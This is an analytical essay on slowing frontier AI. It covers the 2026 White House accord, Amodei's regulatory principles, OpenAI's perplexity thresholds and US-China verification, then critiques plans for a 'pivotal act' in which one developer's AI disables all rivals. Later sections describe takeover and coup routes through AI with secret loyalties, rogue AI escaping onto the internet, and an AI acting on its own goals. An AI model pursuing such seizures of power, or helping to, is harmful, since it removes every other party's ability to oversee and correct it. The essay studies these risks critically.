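On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

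These are sensible precautions, but a company could comply with all of them and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass different tests. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Amodei welcomed it while arguing that the public is in danger if even one company breaks a voluntary promise, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

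The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If these meetings ever produced limits on pace, critics could fairly call them a cartel of insiders posing as a deliberative body. The executives share an outlook and an interest in rules that they can afford but smaller rivals can't. Alberto quotes a similar charge from Chinese state media about Amodei's September plan. The *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to exclude China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

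The best protection against this is a division of roles in which companies can propose ways to measure danger and show outsiders their evidence, while somebody who answers to the public sets the limits. OpenAI accepted this division in June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Antitrust law also helps because it stops companies from calling any convenient agreement a safety measure, though it also makes a good pause harder to arrange.

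### A law with a speed limit

Amodei's November essay is an attempt to get such limits from Congress. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, gives a detailed list of his five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
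2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
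5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety requirements that go with them. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The fifth principle would change developers' incentives the most, because a developer that raced past a threshold would lose the right to train or release its model. It would also make pacing depend on safety instead of a date, which reduces the temptation to cheat near the end. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. In September he said that such caps, and limits on using AI to improve AI, may be easier to get around than rules based on how a model behaves.

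The waiting period is the most novel of the five. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a qualified agency could extend it considerably. If AI kept speeding up research, each generation of models might take less time to build than the one before. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each generation would limit a developer to using about four to six new generations a year to build their successors, however fast the research became. If new models already arrive every three months, a 90-day wait would leave each one nearly out of date before it could help.

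A company could try to avoid the wait by training a series of models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also pass off ordinary research as safety work. Inspectors would therefore need to see how the company used each model day by day, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

Anthropic's framework from June would also require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days, impose civil penalties for false statements, and give whistleblowers legal protection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. These safeguards matter because a law changes the payoffs only if the government can discover violations.

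Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that AI safety experts doubt the plan would stop the most dangerous advances. The plan was still an outline in early December, and President Trump had argued that strict rules would slow America down and let China catch up.

### Would Anthropic be regulating its competitors?

Since 2025, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting rules that serve the company instead of the public. Hot Air makes a cruder version of this argument, claiming that Anthropic and its associates have close financial and personal ties to nearly everyone qualified to audit AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the plan's weakest point. Freedom Bunker quotes his criticism that Amodei says plenty about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials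 who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks the rules would favour companies with "armies of lawyers".

Hot Air reproduces a specific, checkable complaint that Anthropic's proposed rules would reach well beyond the frontier companies Amodei says they are aimed at. Sample legislation that Anthropic reportedly circulated in Congress would apply to models trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or more. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶. If the report is accurate, Anthropic's draft would burden many companies that are far from the frontier. That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but a much weaker reason to have no law.

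Sacks raised product liability as an alternative in his response to Amodei's September essay, as ChinaTalk's panel discussed. Companies would have a reason to be careful if they had to pay for the harm they caused, and no regulator would choose winners. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $15 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $150 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $15 billion. Liability also doesn't reassure a developer that its rivals are pacing. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

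The problem with the auditors is more serious. If most competent evaluators come from the same small community as Anthropic's staff, even honest ones may share the staff's mistakes. Assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking friendly ones, but it wouldn't create evaluators with different backgrounds. Governments would have to train some.

### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI's plan also relies on thresholds, but it starts with a way to measure capability. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year (*Governance of superintelligence*). Nobody could enforce such a limit without a common scale of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as the scale.

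A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To calculate perplexity, one averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign and raises e to the result. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

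OpenAI's published perplexity scores for its own models are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*. These must be logarithms, because perplexity can't fall below 1. If they are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. OpenAI says the latest gains brought large improvements in mathematics and cybersecurity.

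Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to exceed a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models to a defined standard. OpenAI wants monitoring to be the main test at the first threshold, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The scores would also have the advantage of covering unreleased models.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a speed limit, though. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it measures only pretraining. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but scored only slightly better. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and keep making its models more dangerous through the same methods. Companies also divide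 text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would reduce these problems. It hasn't said where the first threshold should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. OpenAI did go first in a small way by publishing its own scores before anyone else agreed to, and it believes this helps its competitors.

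### Developers who do not join

A pact among American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones, and an American law can't penalise them. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a joint three-month pause would use up a third to a half of an American lead of six to nine months. Hot Air reports that Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. On one index, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, was only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

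Amodei wants to slow China down by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and stopping the theft and distillation of American models. Stricter controls could give American developers more time, but they would make it harder to persuade China to join a pact.

Open-weight models are a problem even within a pact. Alaga and Schuett's second step includes restricting access to similar models, which is impossible once anyone can download them. They therefore say that participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models at all. A law could require this of American companies, but if a foreign developer publishes a model that an American agency would have blocked, people everywhere can still use it.

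China may have its own reasons to slow down. According to Hot Air, its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. But two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a plan for achieving recursive self-improvement. It is therefore unclear whether China would gain more from joint pacing than from racing alone, and the government may not have decided.

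If China is willing to make an agreement, the main difficulty is verifying it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the two sides don't trust each other. Amodei orders possible agreements by difficulty, starting with mandatory safety tests and bans on uses such as biological weapons, then limits on AI that improves itself, and finally broader limits on the pace of development. The later ones are harder because a country that secretly broke them could gain a large advantage.

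The United States and China have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The hotline lets one government tell the other about an accident, but gives neither a way to find out how fast the other is advancing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability. The two governments could start this work without agreeing to slow down. If they waited until both wanted to slow down, they might not have time to build a verification system that either would trust.

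## May a small group use its lead to settle the matter for everyone?

If no agreement comes in time, a developer with a large enough lead could try a pivotal act, stopping its rivals for good instead of persuading them. Nobody can do this today, since the leading developers are about level. But a group would have to plan such an act well before it could carry it out, and the plan alone could change how others behave.

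### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the best-known argument for a pivotal act in 2022. It has five steps:

1. An AI far more capable than people would kill everyone unless its developers had made it safe, and they would get only one try.
2. One unsafe project is enough for this, however careful the other developers are.
3. About two years after the leader can build such a system, perhaps five others will be able to as well.
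4. An agreement among the big developers would only postpone the disaster, unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide, which he doesn't expect.
5. The first group with a system it can control must therefore use it to stop the rest.

If the five followers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 67 per cent chance of at least one disaster. A leader that made only its own system safe would leave that risk in place. But if each follower's chance were 2 per cent, the combined chance would be about 10 per cent, and the case for drastic action would be much weaker.

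Yudkowsky also argues that no mild act would work, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A system able to stop every other project on Earth would have to be very powerful, and nothing that powerful is safe just because it is weak in other ways, so he expects any pivotal act to be dangerous. He wrote that he would accept a system that carried one out with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. That makes sense for someone who thinks everybody will otherwise die, but hardly anyone else would accept that risk.

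The argument also weakens the group's own position, because the harder it is to make advanced AI safe, the more dangerous the rivals are and the less likely the group's own system is to be safe enough to use. The unilateralist's curse applies too, since the most optimistic developer would probably act first.

### What the intention does

In an earlier post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody will eventually build an unsafe AGI if allowed to. He denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. Most of his objections concern the years before such a shutdown.

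If a small group planned to settle the matter for everyone, rivals would probably find out, because staff move between companies. They would then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would take more risks to get a powerful system first. The group would need people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. As it grew, its members would know each other less well, and a recruit with ordinary opinions could look like a potential traitor. Critch adds in his second post that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who would break into other companies for the greater good, since they might do the same to their employer. If the group got a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could defend against it.

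These drawbacks matter because most groups that plan a pivotal act will never be able to carry it out. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of getting a decisive lead, and its act would then cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 per cent to 15. Suppose also that its plan frightens rivals into cutting corners, which raises the risk to 32 per cent if the group doesn't get the lead. The overall risk is then 30.3 per cent, slightly higher than if the group had never made the plan.

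Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act overlooks outside help. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and it can show them to influential people who doubted they were possible. Those people can then help regulate the technology. The events of 2026 partly support him, since Mythos and the summer's break-ins got governments' attention but haven't yet produced a legal speed limit.

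He doesn't object to every means of shutting down AI by force. He thinks humanity should be able to disable a system that has escaped onto the internet, for example, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it.

### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

People who favour a pivotal act mostly agree that the United Nations would be a better body to carry it out, but they don't believe anyone can persuade it to. Some commenters on Critch's post complained that he lists the difficulties of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. This is fair, and his posts don't settle which is harder. But supporters of a pivotal act also need to count the harm it would do if it failed, which they seldom do.

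Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability would need nobody's cooperation, and special technology would be unnecessary for someone with unlimited political power. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and a group that can win more political support can use a weaker and therefore safer AI.

A third commenter questioned whether the leader would have to stop anybody. A safe AI could help people defend themselves, for example by developing vaccines quickly, and could deter attackers or help rivals reach a compromise. The commenter later conceded that less careful projects might overtake a careful leader, and that attack may be easier than defence. If so, better defences would give people some more time but might not be enough.

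In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions. He imagines an "immune system" for the internet, with much better security and a network of devices that would disable any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it. He thinks the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once or alarm everyone else.

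Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the idea sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader asked what the system would do if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. These questions show that a shared process might also require coercion. But far more people would have to agree to it first, and any of them could withdraw their contribution if the process began to go wrong.

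### The group as a danger

A group strong enough to stop every other AI project could probably do much more than that. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a few people might use advanced AI to seize a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers to fight and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could do their work would remove that protection.

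They describe three ways it could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that others then use, perhaps in the army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Any group able to carry out a pivotal act is in this third position.

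Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and having independent experts look for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to be open about what their systems can do, and to share powerful capabilities among several parties who can check each other. A secret plan to disable rivals conflicts with nearly all of this. The group would need a system willing to attack other people's property on its orders, and it couldn't share that system without giving up its lead. There would also be fewer people to notice if the AI was pursuing its own goals.

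Technical skill is weak evidence of political restraint, though supporters of pivotal acts sometimes argue that a group competent enough to make advanced AI safe would probably also be sensible enough not to abuse it. The people in charge when the system is ready may also not be the ones who made the plan. Control of a company can change within days, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, and a government could seize the system.

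### Would rival states allow it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would try to sabotage any state that made a bid for dominance through AI. The state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to threaten the survival of other states. Rivals would have a reason to stop it in either case, so assurances that its system was safe wouldn't help.

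Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, is the idea that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a dominant lead in AI. Its proponents claim that it already describes the position of the leading powers. Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes more serious steps, up to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The threat alone might be enough if it led states to avoid provocative projects.

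The threat works best if a state believes it can't trust its rival. Suppose the state regards being dominated as a loss of 100, and an attack would halve the chance of this but bring a loss of 20 from retaliation and other damage. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40 per cent. If its rival's project has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the state assumes a successful rival would dominate it, it attacks. But if it thinks there is an even chance that a successful rival would leave it alone, the chance of being dominated falls to 30 per cent and it holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think preventive war is more plausible when a country won't, or can't, credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A group that only wanted to gain time would find it very hard to make that promise believable, especially if it was working in secret.

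To keep this kind of deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states say clearly what would provoke each step, open their data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities. Without such measures, a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might also not know that secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

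It isn't clear that states would carry out such attacks. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. If he is right, a decisive lead may be impossible, but a state could still attack because it believed one was close.

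Sabotage also imposes an outcome without consent. Its effects are usually more limited unless it starts a war, because the victim can rebuild a data centre.

### Safety first, values later

Some supporters of a pivotal act agree that a few people shouldn't decide humanity's future. They want the group to end the immediate danger and leave everything else open. This resembles the "long reflection" that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill discuss, Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). They think humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, and then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best.

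Ord and MacAskill favor a period of moral reflection because people have often been sure of moral views that later generations found appalling. If the Romans had been able to fix their values permanently, the world might still have slavery. The reflection would be open to many cultures and kinds of knowledge. Ord doesn't think it would have to answer every question, only that it would have to come before choices that nobody could undo. MacAskill thinks a full version is unlikely but treats it as an ideal to get closer to.

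He also admits a paradox in it, since the world might have to fix some rules and institutions in place to stop anyone from fixing their values permanently. The economist Robin Hanson objects that stopping everyone from making irreversible choices for so long would take something like a world government, which could itself become permanent.

A group that says it will only make the world safe faces a serious problem, because it would still have to make decisions about values, and some of those decisions could last a long time. It would have to decide which research was too dangerous to allow, and so which patients would wait longer for a cure. It would also have to decide who could take part in the reflection and when the danger was over.

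Neither Ord nor MacAskill says that a private group may use force to reach the first stage. Governments could also reach it through treaties, better defences and limits on dangerous research.

### An act that only buys time

Acting alone is easiest to justify in a case like this. One developer has strong evidence that a careless rival is a few months from building a system that will kill everyone. The developer has shown governments the evidence, and they have done nothing. Its own AI is reliable and can halt the training of advanced AI everywhere for two years without hurting anyone. After the two years, the developer will hand its AI over to an international body.

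If all of this were certain, it would be hard to tell the developer to stand by and let everyone die. The act would pass the first test of an emergency licence, since waiting would let the harm happen. But a group could easily believe it was in this situation when it wasn't, and the promise of a temporary halt would be hard to keep.

A halt fixed at two years might solve nothing. If the world still had no way to control dangerous AI when it ended, the race would resume with rivals who were angry and better prepared. But if the group could extend the halt until it judged the world ready, the halt might never end. In either case, the group would need to watch every large data centre and be able to shut any of them down, so even a temporary halt would require enormous power.

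The group would have to stop its own development too. Otherwise it would spend two years improving its AI while nobody else could, and its lead would be much larger when the halt ended. It could lift the halt by letting others start training again, but everyone would know that it could impose another.

Handing over control would be harder still. A national government would probably use the system in its own interest, and vetoes could paralyse the UN Security Council. If the group created a new body, the group would have to choose its members. Whichever recipient it chose, the handover would depend on the group's goodwill, because anyone strong enough to force it to keep its promise could probably have stopped the original act.

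The group's goodwill would also have to last as long as the deliberation. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that the group would decide to keep its power permanently, the cumulative chance would be about 10 per cent over two years and 64 per cent over twenty. Longer deliberation would therefore make it more likely that the group would stop the world from acting on its conclusions.

The Roman republic gave dictators exceptional powers in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave them up on time. But the Senate and the other magistrates stayed in place, and these dictators had no armies loyal only to them. Sulla and Caesar did have such armies, and both took the office without a time limit. Sulla later chose to resign, while Caesar ruled until he was assassinated.

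A group could try to bind itself in advance. It could divide control among several independent parties, so that the halt would end unless most of them renewed it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, and an AI could perhaps be built to stop obeying the group after a certain date. But outsiders would need to inspect the system before trusting either arrangement, and the group would have to let them refuse to take part. The steps that would make a handover believable would therefore mean that the group was no longer acting alone, and bring its act closer to a joint decision.

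### How it compares with a release or a pause

An ordinary release exposes other people to risk but leaves them free to respond. A pivotal act would also take away their ability to choose differently.

| Choice | Can the actor undo it? | Whom does it bind? | Who can correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Yes, though it may not regain its position | The developer | The developer, while rivals carry on |
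| Releasing a model on its own servers | Mostly, but not harm already done | Nobody | The developer, regulators and courts |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Nobody | Others can only build defences |
| Forcing a temporary halt | Perhaps, if it chooses to | Every other developer and government | Mainly the group itself |
| Carrying out a pivotal act | No | Everyone, including future generations | Probably nobody |

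The table doesn't rank the choices by how bad they are, because publishing the weights of a very dangerous model could still do more harm than a brief forced halt. Who can reverse a decision also matters, since a halt that only the group can end gives little protection to people who disagree with it, even if ending it would be technically easy.

Supporters can reply that doing nothing is also irreversible if a rival then kills everyone. This is true, so the test can't rule out a pivotal act in every case, but we can use it to work out how bad the alternative would have to be to justify one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the group's own AI fails disastrously and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance that the group keeps its power for good. The act then has a 36 per cent chance of an irreparable outcome, so it would reduce the overall danger only if the risk without it was higher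 than that. Yudkowsky thinks it is much higher, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the risk from AI at 10 per cent even with rapid progress.

A developer could reduce some of the danger now by promising never to use its AI to disable other people's, and by letting outside evaluators look for signs that it is preparing to. Evaluators couldn't rule out a secret plan, and the developer might break its promise in a real emergency. But the promise would give rivals less reason to fear the developer, which would give up little by making it while nobody has a decisive lead.
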